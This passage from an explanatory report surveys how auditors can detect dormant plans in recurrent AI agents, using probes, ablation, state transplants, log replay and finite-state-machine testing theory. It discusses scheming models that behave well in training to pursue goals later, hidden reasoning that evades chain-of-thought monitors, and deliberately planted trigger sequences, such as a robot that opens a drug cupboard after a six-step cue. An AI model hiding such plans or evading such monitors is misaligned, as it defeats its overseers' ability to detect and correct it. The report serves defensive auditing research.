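| 2 | 7, then 7 | 2, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| 3 | 6, then 8 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 |

The robot arm showed the same pattern when it worked from camera images. Nearly all agents grasped from the correct side, which they had to choose two steps after the cue, but they differed in whether they retained the slot about twenty steps later. In a new set of eight runs, plain training produced no agent that kept both cues, while adding the prediction task produced six.

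An auditor cannot rely on long delays to prevent dormant plans, though. A GRU with 128 numbers in its state, trained by plain imitation, remembered a T-maze cue for 100 steps in seven of eight runs, while the 16-value code failed in all eight even with the prediction task. GRUs with four or eight numbers also failed, although other parts of those networks were smaller too. The difficulty seems to come largely from training a very compact state, and most recurrent agents have much larger states.

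### What can cross the end of an episode

A plan can outlast an episode if it is stored in a hidden state that isn't cleared, weights that are still being trained, files the agent can reopen, or a physical environment that isn't reset. A change of a few millimetres in the environment can be enough to preserve a plan.

Information affects a later episode only if the agent stores and uses it. One of Li and colleagues' arms held its gripper in positions 5.7 cm apart for the two slots but chose between the slots at chance. A trace in the environment or in a hidden state is therefore not by itself evidence of a plan.

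### Training that rewards carrying something over

Some agents learn to use a state that isn't cleared between episodes because training rewards it, as it did for the *RL²* agents of Duan and colleagues. In their maze task, each step reduced the reward by 0.04 and reaching the target added 1. If a ten-step detour in the first episode reveals a shortcut that saves 25 steps in the second, the detour lowers the first episode's reward by 0.40 and the shortcut raises the second's by 1.00. The trial's total reward therefore rises by 0.60 before discounting.

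The agents learned to carry useful information from one episode to the next. In small mazes, the average successful run took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of these mazes, the second run was no longer than the first. Training had used two episodes per trial. When the researchers allowed five, the later episodes took 43 to 44 steps, so the agents kept most of their gain but did not improve further. Occasionally an agent forgot where the target was and searched again. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that cleared part of the hidden state after every episode, and these did no better than the simple design.

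An agent trained in this way goes on learning after its weights stop changing. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM on games with two levers that paid out with unknown probabilities, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new games of 100 pulls each. The agent worked out which lever was better in each game, and lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, though more than the optimal one. Without its last reward as an input, it played at chance level. *RL²* works in the same way. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes its weights as changing only once every several episodes, while its hidden state adapts throughout. Freezing an agent's weights therefore does not guarantee that it will later behave as it did in testing.

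An auditor also has to ask what a developer means by an episode. Wang and colleagues cleared the LSTM's state at the start of every episode, but their episode was a whole game, so the state could still carry information between pulls, which they called trials. Duan and colleagues called each pull an episode and the whole game a trial. The two groups built nearly the same system, but only Duan and colleagues' description suggests that information passes between episodes.

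### Incentives that reach into later episodes

Training can also unintentionally reward influence over later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the situations they will face. They call an incentive hidden if the behaviour it encourages would improve performance but the training process would not teach that behaviour. A seemingly harmless change to training can reveal the incentive.

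In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by ½ but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained each learner on its current reward alone. Each round was therefore in effect its own episode, and the learner should have defected, as it did with ordinary training.

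They then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents now often cooperated. Each learner's own updates still favoured defecting, but cooperators had better scores when the method selected which learners to copy.

These agents had no hidden state and no observations. Their whole policy was a single number that set how often they defected, and the environment recorded the last move. An auditor would have found no plan in them to influence the next round, because selection had produced that influence without one. A company that trains several versions of an agent and keeps whichever performs best over a month might create the same kind of selection pressure.

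Population-based training is not the only cause. Even when selection happened after every round, some agents cooperated. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation correlates with high scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made the same mistake without any selection in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point the researchers chose to make the mistake possible.

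Their remedy is context swapping. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each acts in a situation left by another. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy, so selection no longer favors learners that cooperate. In these tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

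The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a system recommended news articles to users whose interests and loyalty changed with what they saw. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made the users change faster. Swapping learners between copies of the environment had no significant effect on how fast the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies become increasingly different, so a learner that moves between them needs different behaviour in each. A recurrent learner would pose a further problem because it would carry its hidden state into each new copy. Swapping would stop it from benefiting from changes it made to its surroundings, but not from information stored in its hidden state.

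Later work has tried to define and remove such incentives more generally. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that may change what people want. It defines an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Influence on later episodes could be defined the same way. This definition is strict because a single optimal policy that avoids such influence is enough to rule out an incentive, even though training might find one that doesn't.

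*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) groups context swapping with other methods that change an agent's training environment to remove unwanted incentives. It also describes an earlier proposal to score an agent as if part of the world had developed as it would have after a neutral decision. An agent scored this way gains nothing from altering that part.

*MONA* (2025) changes the reward instead. The agent optimises only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks good for the future. The paper proves that, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, such an agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval. The proof assumes that nothing outside the training objective selects agents by their later results, and the prisoner's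 dilemma experiments also show why this assumption is needed.

Rewarding a recurrent agent only for immediate results can still train it to form a dormant plan, because training works backwards from the rewarded action to the weights that stored an earlier cue. Stopping this backward calculation at the end of each episode removes one direct pressure to carry plans into the next, although the agent's state may still carry over.

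### Plans that can exist and plans that training produces

Much of this evidence comes from systems that researchers built to show the effect. Yang and colleagues trained their policies to respond to a cue, Duan and colleagues rewarded agents for using earlier episodes, and Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into their environments. These experiments show that recurrent agents can carry lasting changes and that training can favour influence on later episodes, but an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often either happens unintentionally.

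Ordinary training produces dormant plans when a task rewards them. Some of Li and colleagues' robot arms learned by plain imitation to keep the slot in memory, and the Sokoban agents stored a box's later moves in separate channels after training on reward alone. It is harder to say whether training also produces plans that the task does not need.

Li and colleagues' agents often held more information than they needed. After the grasp, when 1 bit was enough, successful agents with plain training held 1.38 bits on average in one setting. Agents that kept learning to predict future actions until the end of training held 2.14. In this second group, the choice of grasp, which was no longer needed, accounted for at most 0.02 bits. About half of the surplus was about the object's starting position, which slightly changes how the arm moves. When the researchers retrained the agents with a fixed starting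 position, the surplus fell from 1.16 to 0.23 bits. The part of the surplus they identified was harmless, but they did not explain all of it.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a more worrying case, where a model has a goal beyond the current episode and behaves well in training in order to pursue it later. One argument against this is that the model would have to use computation to work out why it should behave well, and training may favour models that use that computation on the task. The report roughly estimates that this reasoning would take 0.1% of the available computation in a network without recurrence, and expects this disadvantage to outweigh any advantage of having a simpler goal. But it says the estimate may not apply to models with more recurrent processing, or with a memory that lets them avoid repeating the decision. A recurrent agent could do the reasoning once and carry the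 conclusion forward in a single bit.

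## Reading and editing the hidden state

If a recurrent agent carried a conclusion about later episodes in a single bit, an auditor with access to the hidden state could look for that bit. Reading and editing the state work best when the auditor already suspects something specific, and the results are harder to interpret when the same numbers hold both memories and unfinished reasoning.

### What a probe needs

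A probe learns from examples, so the auditor has to name a concept and collect hidden states labelled with the right answer. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. The agents could sense only their own position and heading. The researchers used collision labels from the simulator to train a linear probe to test whether the hidden state encoded collisions. The probe classified 98% of held-out states correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy.

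A linear probe with 3,072 weights can fit about 3,000 arbitrary labels perfectly, so it should be tested on held-out states. These should come from different episodes than the training states, because an agent's state changes little between neighbouring steps.

The auditor also needs a baseline trained on the raw observations, like the Sokoban probes that saw only the picture of the board. The drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* could probably sense its position when its hidden state was read, so finding the position in that state is weak evidence of memory. The state also held information that was no longer in the current observation, which is stronger evidence. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from their agents' states, they used another baseline, a network with random weights that they moved along the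 same paths. The decoded plans overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average for the trained agents and 12.5% for the random network.

The main obstacle to training a probe to detect a plan is obtaining labels. The auditor can label earlier hidden states using the agent's later actions, but this works only for plans the agent carried out. If the agent plans to act only after an event that never occurs in the recordings, the probe has no positive examples of that plan to learn from.

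### What a probe can get wrong

In a mixed state, the same label can describe both what the agent remembers and what it plans to do. Every trained T-maze agent that saw the "up" cue then turns up, so a probe for the cue and a probe for the turn have identical labels and learn the same weights. Separating them would require runs in which the agent saw one cue and turned the other way, which a well-trained agent rarely produces.

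A probe also detects only the information the auditor chose to look for. The agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* keeps an exact record of up to 32 recent steps and a summary of everything earlier. The summary consists of four vectors of 256 numbers each, and the agent rewrites it whenever the record fills up. In one task, the agent searches a dark room for a key, and a linear readout of the summary recovered the key's position well. But agents with a single summary vector did about as well on this task as agents with four. The task therefore left much of the summary's capacity unneeded, and a readout of the key's position cannot show what else the summary contained.

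Language models that reason without writing their steps down raise several further problems. Two such models, Coconut and CODI, compute a few internal vectors between the question and the answer and feed each one back in as the next input. Earlier researchers found that, on puzzles about following links through a graph, Coconut's vectors seemed to represent several routes at once and then narrow them down. They also found that CODI's vectors decoded to intermediate results on arithmetic problems, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

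Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared these models with controls, all built on the small language model GPT-2. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but had fixed, learned inputs in place of the fed-back vectors, so it had no recurrence. It showed the same narrowing on graphs, and on arithmetic its decoded vectors matched the intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Another control kept the recurrence but mixed up the order of the training stages, and its graph pattern ran the other way. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that recurrence does the reasoning. The researchers then removed the vectors when testing the models:

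| Model | Graph accuracy, with and without vectors | Arithmetic accuracy, with and without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Coconut with mixed-up training | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on the task where its answers hardly depended on the vectors. To find what carried the answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different question and copied in internal activity from the original run, one position at a time or in groups. Copying the activity at the prompt's words largely restored the original output, while copying the vectors had no effect. An auditor who probed only the vectors would have missed the activity that carried the answer, just as the 1.06-bit readout of the robot arm did not capture the GRU state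 behind it.

The encoding may also change during the computation. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each vector that most influenced the model's error. In CODI's arithmetic, these directions rotated a long way from one vector to the next, so a probe fitted to the second vector might fail on the third even if the information were still there. An auditor can train a separate probe for each step, but this requires more labels.

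### Monitoring reasoning that nobody can read

Latent reasoning can still be monitored to some extent despite these problems. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. They put the correct answer into the question as the user's guess and ran every question with and without it. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Few of the models did this reliably, so the researchers first trained them to use hints, which made the behaviour partly artificial. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranked a random case of reliance above a random case without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

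In most cases, the best monitor was a probe on the model's internal activity while it produced the answer, whether the preceding reasoning was written or latent. Written reasoning helped monitors that read only text, but mainly in maths. When a model relied on the hint in a maths question, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't. In commonsense questions, where a model can find plausible support for almost any option, the answer was missing from the reasoning only 26% of the time when the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% when it didn't.

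Decoders recovered intermediate steps in maths too. Ferreira and colleagues turned the latent vectors into text by finding which words each vector would produce if the model had to output a word at that point. The text was noisy but often contained numbers from the correct calculation, and a monitor trained on it did about as well as one given written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the same method produced mostly unreadable fragments. A decoder trained alongside one of the models to turn its vectors into text did no better, repeating almost the same phrase for every vector.

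The probes also became less reliable on some unfamiliar data. The probes for the two latent models still scored 0.87 and 0.85 on a new set of maths problems, but on a new set of commonsense questions their scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25, to 0.74 and 0.53. A probe that has dropped to near guessing still gives confident-looking numbers, so an auditor needs labelled examples from the setting where the agent will work.

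Looped language models repeat their internal passes before producing each word, but they also write out their reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of passes in the Ouro model family. They gave the models an answer in the prompt, told them to conceal its influence, and scored how often the written reasoning still revealed it. When the smaller Ouro model went from four passes to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on five other tasks changed little, and neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance explained the drops.

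Looping alone may not be the cause. Another looped model averaged 78.8% under the same instruction, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison is rough. An auditor still has reason to look inside a model whose written reasoning appears complete. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hidden objective can decide a language model's output without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

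### Removing part of a state

Ablation tests whether an agent uses what a probe has found. The auditor removes the probe's direction from the state, lets the agent continue, and compares its behaviour with an untouched run. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The auditor then repeats the edit with random directions, because any disturbance might change behaviour a little.

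In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) read and edited the hidden states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The "low" state changes several times for each change of the "high" state, and the answer comes from the high state. Linear probes predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a maze solution connected start and goal with about 94%, but removing the directions the probes used affected the model no more than removing random directions. Setting the whole high state to zero at every step cut Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

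The model depended on the state, but the probes had not found the part it used. It may still have used the rules of Sudoku. Suppose a state stores the same bit in two units, and the probe relies on the first. Removing the probe's direction then clears one copy, but the agent can still use the other. Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders to look for more influential features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, so the useful content seems to be spread widely.

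Ablation can also overstate how much an agent depends on the information removed. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* reports that an agent whose summary was cleared at every rewrite did worse on a card-counting task than an agent that had never had a summary. Losing the information cannot explain all of the damage, because the second agent lacked it too. Training had not prepared the first agent for an empty summary, so part of the damage came from the unfamiliar input.

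### Transplanting a state

A state transplant uses a hidden state that the agent actually reached, rather than an empty or scrambled one. The most informative version combines each of two histories with each of two present situations. Suppose a hospital robot has learned in one recorded run that the clean linen is in the east store, and in another that it is in the west store. In the first run, the robot faces north and turns right. In the second, it faces west and drives straight on. The auditor saves the hidden state from each run just before these moves and swaps the two.

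| History and direction faced | If the state holds the store's location | If it holds a ready-made move | If the robot ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, facing north (recorded) | Right | Right | Right |
| West, facing west (recorded) | Straight on | Straight on | Straight on |
| East, facing west (transplant) | Turn round | Right | Straight on |
| West, facing north (transplant) | Left | Straight on | Right |

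The recorded runs fit all three explanations, but either transplant distinguishes them. As a control, the auditor should also swap states between two runs with the same history. If that changes the robot's behaviour, the procedure itself is disturbing the agent.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* did this kind of swap within one trained agent. When the researchers gave the agent a summary from another room, its behaviour shifted towards that room, and it tended to visit that room's key position first. Leaving the summary in place but stopping the agent from reading it removed the summary's benefit in the key task. Blocking the older entries in the record of recent steps reduced performance about as much, so transplanting the summary alone would transfer only part of the agent's stored information.

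Wijmans and colleagues transplanted memories between two agents. The first walked through a house to its target, and a second blind agent then started from the same place with the first agent's final state. The second agent cut out detours, so its paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. It did equally well on the return journey. Memories from a random network helped no more than empty ones, and efficiency was 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than with either. But the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so it served partly as a very capable probe. Its success shows that the state contained a usable map, though the first agent may not have used it in the same way.

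Replacing a state with one from another input can reveal that the model relies on it, even when ablation makes it look unimportant. In HRM's mazes, setting the low state to zero throughout lowered the share of valid paths by only 8.5 points, compared with 32.5 for the high state. Replacing the low state with one from another maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onward, while replacing the high state had little effect until the last step. Perhaps the model can rebuild a missing low state from the current maze but follows a wrong one.

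### Varying only the thinking time

The transplanted robot that heads for the east store may remember that the linen is there, or it may already have a plan to go there. The swap moves both together. To separate them, an auditor can hold the inputs fixed and vary only how long the agent computes:

1. Save the state h⁰ when the last new information arrives.
2. Let the agent update n more times with the same input, and save hⁿ.
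3. Put h⁰ and hⁿ into the same new situation and compare what the agent does.

The two hidden states, one with extra updates and one without, come from the same history and facts. If the agent behaves differently, the extra computation caused the difference, as long as the extra updates add no information. A robot that stands still for five steps learns that five steps have passed and that nothing has moved, so running the extra updates between observations is a cleaner test. Extra updates might also make the agent forget something, which could change its behavior.

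HRM suits this test because it receives the same puzzle at every update. Rodrigues and Kang moved states between steps of the same Sudoku run. Putting a later high state into an earlier step slightly improved accuracy, and putting an earlier one into a later step reduced it. Freezing the high state after the first step reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low state had almost no effect. Since the puzzle never changed, the high state was carrying the progress of the computation.

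This progress looks gradual on average, but it can be sudden on a single puzzle. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked HRM's error one puzzle at a time. On hard Sudokus, the error often stayed level for many updates and then dropped to zero almost at once. Some states pulled the computation towards a wrong answer and kept it there. In one puzzle, the model reached the correct solution in one or two updates when it started close to it, but could stay trapped indefinitely when it started close to the wrong one. An auditor who reads a state just before the error drops may find no trace of the answer the model is about to give, so one reading isn't enough.

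More computation can also make an answer worse. When Ren and Liu gave HRM very easy Sudokus, with only a row or a single cell missing, it kept the right answer in only about 75% of cases. Adding easier puzzles to its training data fixed this.

The method reveals little once the agent has finished planning. After the robot has settled on the east store, further updates change nothing, so h⁰ and hⁿ lead to the same behaviour. The auditor then learns only that no relevant computation was under way after h⁰. Saving the state earlier may catch the plan being formed, but if the agent decides in the same update in which it learns the fact, as the T-maze agent can, no state contains the fact without the plan.

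### Rebuilding the state from logs

An auditor with complete records can also check where the hidden state came from by recomputing it and comparing the result with the state the agent actually had. If the two match, nothing outside the records contributed to the state. A mismatch may mean that the agent received an unlogged input, or that somebody edited its state or failed to clear it despite a logged reset.

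Two computers can round the same sum differently, and a recurrent network may amplify the difference over thousands of steps, so the saved and recomputed states may not match exactly. The auditor can replay the log on several machines to see how large such differences normally are, then run the agent from both states to see whether the gap affects its actions.

Replaying only part of the log shows how far back the agent's useful memory goes. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt their agents' hidden states by starting from zero and replaying only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached their target, and their performance kept improving until k was about 1,000. An auditor could similarly replay only the part of the log from the current episode. If the agent then acts differently, something from an earlier episode was influencing it.

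A perfect match narrows the search for the cause of any plan to the weights, the starting state, the random draws and the log. It doesn't show that the agent has no plan, since replay also rebuilds any plan that came from the logged inputs.

### When an edit changes nothing

An edit with no effect may mean that the agent doesn't need the information, or that nothing in the test made the agent use it. This problem is easiest to see in an external memory of separate notes. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, studied language models that store many notes but read only a few for each question. For a given question, they split the value of a note m into two factors:

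value of storing m = P(the model reads m) × (benefit of m when read)

Suppose one note would raise the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, but the search never retrieves it, while another note is always retrieved but doesn't help. For both notes, the retrieval rate multiplied by the benefit is zero, so deleting either one leaves the model's answers unchanged. Behnam and Wang prove that adding and deleting notes cannot reveal the benefit of a note the model never reads. On two benchmarks, the model never read 54% and 67% of the notes that the questions required.

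To address this, they intervene on which notes the model reads. They reserve some places in the model's context for randomly chosen notes, each with a known probability, and compare answers with and without a given note. On the first benchmark, this raised the chance of ranking a required note above an unneeded one from 0.54 to 0.66. The gain came from notes the model otherwise seldom or never read. For notes it already read at least 80% of the time, random deletion worked about as well.

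A dormant plan in a hidden state poses the same problem, because removing it looks harmless until an input arrives that would have activated it. But an auditor can't make the agent read one part of its hidden state as easily as they can put a note in a language model's context. The closest equivalent is to run the agent from both the original and the edited state in many different situations, including rare ones, and hope that at least one requires the information.

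### What the findings can support

Finding a plan in the hidden state and confirming it by editing gives an auditor strong evidence that the agent uses that plan. Suppose a probe predicts from the hospital robot's state, in held-out runs, that it will go to the east store, and is clearly more accurate than a probe trained on the robot's past observations. Suppose also that editing the state to encode "west" sends the robot west, while random edits of the same size don't. These results would be hard to explain unless the state contained a representation of the destination that the robot uses. This conclusion still assumes that the edited states are close enough to states the robot reaches on its own, and that the effect holds beyond the tested situations.

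The same work gives little evidence about whether the robot has another plan. The auditor only tested for linen stores, and only in the hidden state. Finding a plan to visit the charger on Friday would have required separate labels and a separate test, and finding a note in a file would have required searching the files. Even if the edits changed nothing on a Tuesday, the robot could still have the Friday plan.

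## Testing an agent with memory through its behaviour

A probe trained on linen stores cannot detect the hospital robot's plan to drive to the charger on Friday, but an auditor who simulates a Friday may see the robot do it, even without knowing beforehand that the plan existed or where the robot stored it. Behavioural tests need no access to the hidden state, and they can reveal a plan that changes the robot's actions whether it is stored in the hidden state, the weights or a file. However, a test shows only what the agent does after the inputs it received, and an agent with memory may act differently only after one particular history.

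### What no finite experiment can settle

The theory of these tests treats the agent as a finite-state machine, which has a finite set of states and, for each state and input, one output and one next state. A deterministic recurrent agent with fixed weights fits this description if its observations come from a finite set, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. But the number of states can be enormous. The 512 numbers in a foraging agent's state, at 16 bits each, allow 2⁸¹⁹² combinations, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

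In 1956, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about an unknown machine from the outside. His answer, quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), was that for any machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the first. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) argues for the same limit on the grounds that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave correctly for N inputs and differently after that.

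As Fields explains, experiments can set a lower limit on an agent's number of states but never an upper one. If a robot has responded to the same view of a corridor in three different ways, it must have at least three states. It could have a million, most of which the tests never reached. An auditor can get an upper limit from the architecture, but a limit of 10²⁴⁶⁶ states is too large to help. Any general conclusion from behavioural tests therefore needs an extra assumption, for example about how many states the agent really uses or how closely the tests resemble its later work.

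### Differences that show later and differences that never show

Some parts of a state don't affect the present action but will affect a later one, and other parts can never affect any action. Control engineers study this under the name of observability. A state is observable if the inputs and outputs over time are enough to determine it. Take an agent whose hidden state is three numbers:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + bₜ, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ, cₜ₊₁ = aₜ + ½cₜ, action = aₜ

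If a is 0, the agent's action is 0 whether b is 0 or 1. One step later, the action is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so b was a dormant difference. The number c takes in information from a, but the action, a and b do not depend on c. This means c cannot affect what the agent does, so no test of its behaviour can reveal c or needs to.

In a fully linear agent, hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Boₜ and the action is Chₜ. If two copies start in states h and h′ and receive the same observations, their actions after t steps differ by

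CAᵗ(h − h′)

When a linear agent is run from two different starting states on the same observations, the observations cancel out of the difference between its outputs. If the state has n numbers and this difference is zero for the first n steps, it is zero forever. Running a linear agent with a 512-number state for 512 steps, on any observations, would therefore reveal every difference between the starting states that could ever affect its outputs, except those too small to measure.

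Gated cells lack this property. What they keep depends on their inputs, so a difference between two states may appear only after one particular sequence of observations. The same is true of state-space models in which A varies with the input.

Testing finite-state machines has a comparable limit. Two states are equivalent if no sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ, and Yannakakis notes in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that tests cannot tell equivalent states apart. If two of a machine's n states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n inputs separates them, but the auditor has to find it.

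A part of the state that cannot affect output, such as c, is harmless only while the agent stays as it is. Further training could connect c to the action, and another program might read c from a log. The auditor also has to count every output. If c changes how much power the robot draws, and another machine responds to the power supply, c affects that machine.

### Working out which state the agent is in

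Even an auditor who knows exactly how a machine works may not know which state it is in. A distinguishing sequence is a series of inputs that lets the auditor work out from the machine's outputs which state it started in, and a homing sequence lets the auditor work out which state it ends in.

Suppose a robot remembers that the clean linen is in the east, west or north store, and the auditor can ask it only about the east and west stores. The questions themselves affect its memory:

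| The robot remembers | Asked about the east store | Asked about the west store |
|---|---|---|
| East | Yes, and it still remembers east | No, and it still remembers east |
| West | No, and it still remembers west | Yes, and it still remembers west |
| North | No, and it now remembers west | No, and it now remembers east |

Asking about the east store is a homing sequence, because the robot remembers east after answering yes and west after answering no. But this robot has no distinguishing sequence. After a "no" to the east question, the auditor cannot tell whether the robot remembered west or north before, because the robot's state no longer contains that information. If the auditor asks about west first, a "no" makes east and north indistinguishable in the same way.

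Moore also studied this problem. Svozil explains in *Finite automata models of quantized systems* that different inputs can reveal different properties of the starting state while moving the machine into a state that no longer depends on where it started. *Computational universes* notes that this loss occurs only when the experimenter has a single copy of the machine. With two copies, the auditor can ask one copy of the robot about the east store and the other about the west, and two answers of "no" mean north. An auditor who can save and restore the hidden state has as many copies as needed, which is a good reason to ask for that access even when all the tests are behavioural.

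Homing sequences exist for more machines than distinguishing sequences do. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) notes that every machine with no two equivalent states has a homing sequence, but that deciding whether one exists below a given length is NP-hard.

*Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* also shows that when two machines receive the same inputs, running one's homing sequence and then the other's homes both. An auditor can therefore home two robots at once.

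### Checking an agent against a specification

Often the auditor has a description of how the agent should behave and wants to know whether it does. Engineers call this conformance testing. The classic procedure is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. It assumes that the tester can return the machine to its starting state before each test. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes the set of tests as

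T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

Each test joins three input sequences. The first, from P, brings the machine to one of the n states in the specification. The second is any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs. The third, from W, checks which state the machine has reached by distinguishing it from the others.

The number k is how many states the real machine may have beyond those in the specification. If there are k extra states, the tester can reach each one from a familiar state in at most k inputs, and needs one more input to check what happens next. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that when k is zero, a machine that passes and has no more states than the specification must give the right outputs for all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

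*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes k as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the machine. The total length of the tests can grow exponentially with k, in proportion to dᵏ⁺¹n³ for d possible inputs, according to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016). Vaandrager and Melse note that one extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. If a specification has 20 states and the real agent has one additional bit, k may be 20. With ten possible observations, the middle piece alone then has more than 10²¹ versions.

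Vaandrager and Melse found a better way to state what such tests prove. They assume that every state lies within k inputs of a familiar scenario, instead of limiting the number of states. In their example, a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the older guarantee covers machines with up to 57 states for k = 2, while the new one covers machines with up to 9,309. Two widely used methods already provide the new guarantee without additional tests.

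An engineer can judge this assumption more easily than a count of states. Many faults probably lie a step or two away from normal operation. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with k, and the assumption excludes plans that wait for a long, unusual cue.

### A six-step combination lock

Moore used combination locks to show how bad the problem can get. Suppose the hospital robot sorts what it observes into ten kinds, such as a closed door, a nurse or an empty bed. It behaves normally until it observes six particular kinds in a particular order, and then it opens the drug cupboard. To do this, it only has to remember how many correct observations it has just seen, from zero to five, which takes six states instead of one.

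There are 10⁶, or one million, possible six-step sequences. An auditor who resets the robot and shows it six observations chosen uniformly at random has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cue. After n such tests, the chance of having hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about three million tests. Each additional step in the cue multiplies the work by ten:

| Steps in the cue | Possible sequences | Random tests for a 95% chance | Time at one test per second |
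|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 9 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

Testing the sequences in order is somewhat better, since a million tests are then certain to include the cue. If the lock can start counting at any moment, the auditor can replace the separate tests with a single stream of 1,000,005 observations that contains every six-step sequence once. But no method avoids the exponential growth as long as wrong attempts all look the same.

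*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) shows that hard-to-reach states are the main obstacle to learning a machine from its behaviour. It defines a machine's cover time as the number of random steps that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever the machine starts. If the cover time is moderate, an experimenter can learn the whole machine in a reasonable time. But the experimenter has to know an upper limit on the cover time beforehand, because a combination lock looks like a machine with a single state until someone enters the right combination.

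Training has little opportunity to build such a lock by accident, because a cue that comes up once in a million episodes will seldom come up in training. Trained networks also tend to react to inputs that resemble a cue, so a tester has more ways to trigger the response. Both points are reassuring about accidental locks, but not about a developer or intruder who plants a cue deliberately, as Yang and colleagues did in their recurrent policies. A robot with a camera can also receive far more than ten kinds of observation.

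### Learning the whole machine, with and without a reset

An auditor without a specification can try to reconstruct the machine from its behaviour. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that does this for machines that answer yes or no to a sequence of inputs. It keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of inputs from the start and each column is a continuation. To fill in a cell, the experimenter resets the machine, runs the row's sequence followed by the column's, and records the answer. The algorithm treats rows with the same answers as the same state. It then proposes a machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to extend the table. The lecture notes *DFA learning* state that the number of questions is polynomial in the number of states.

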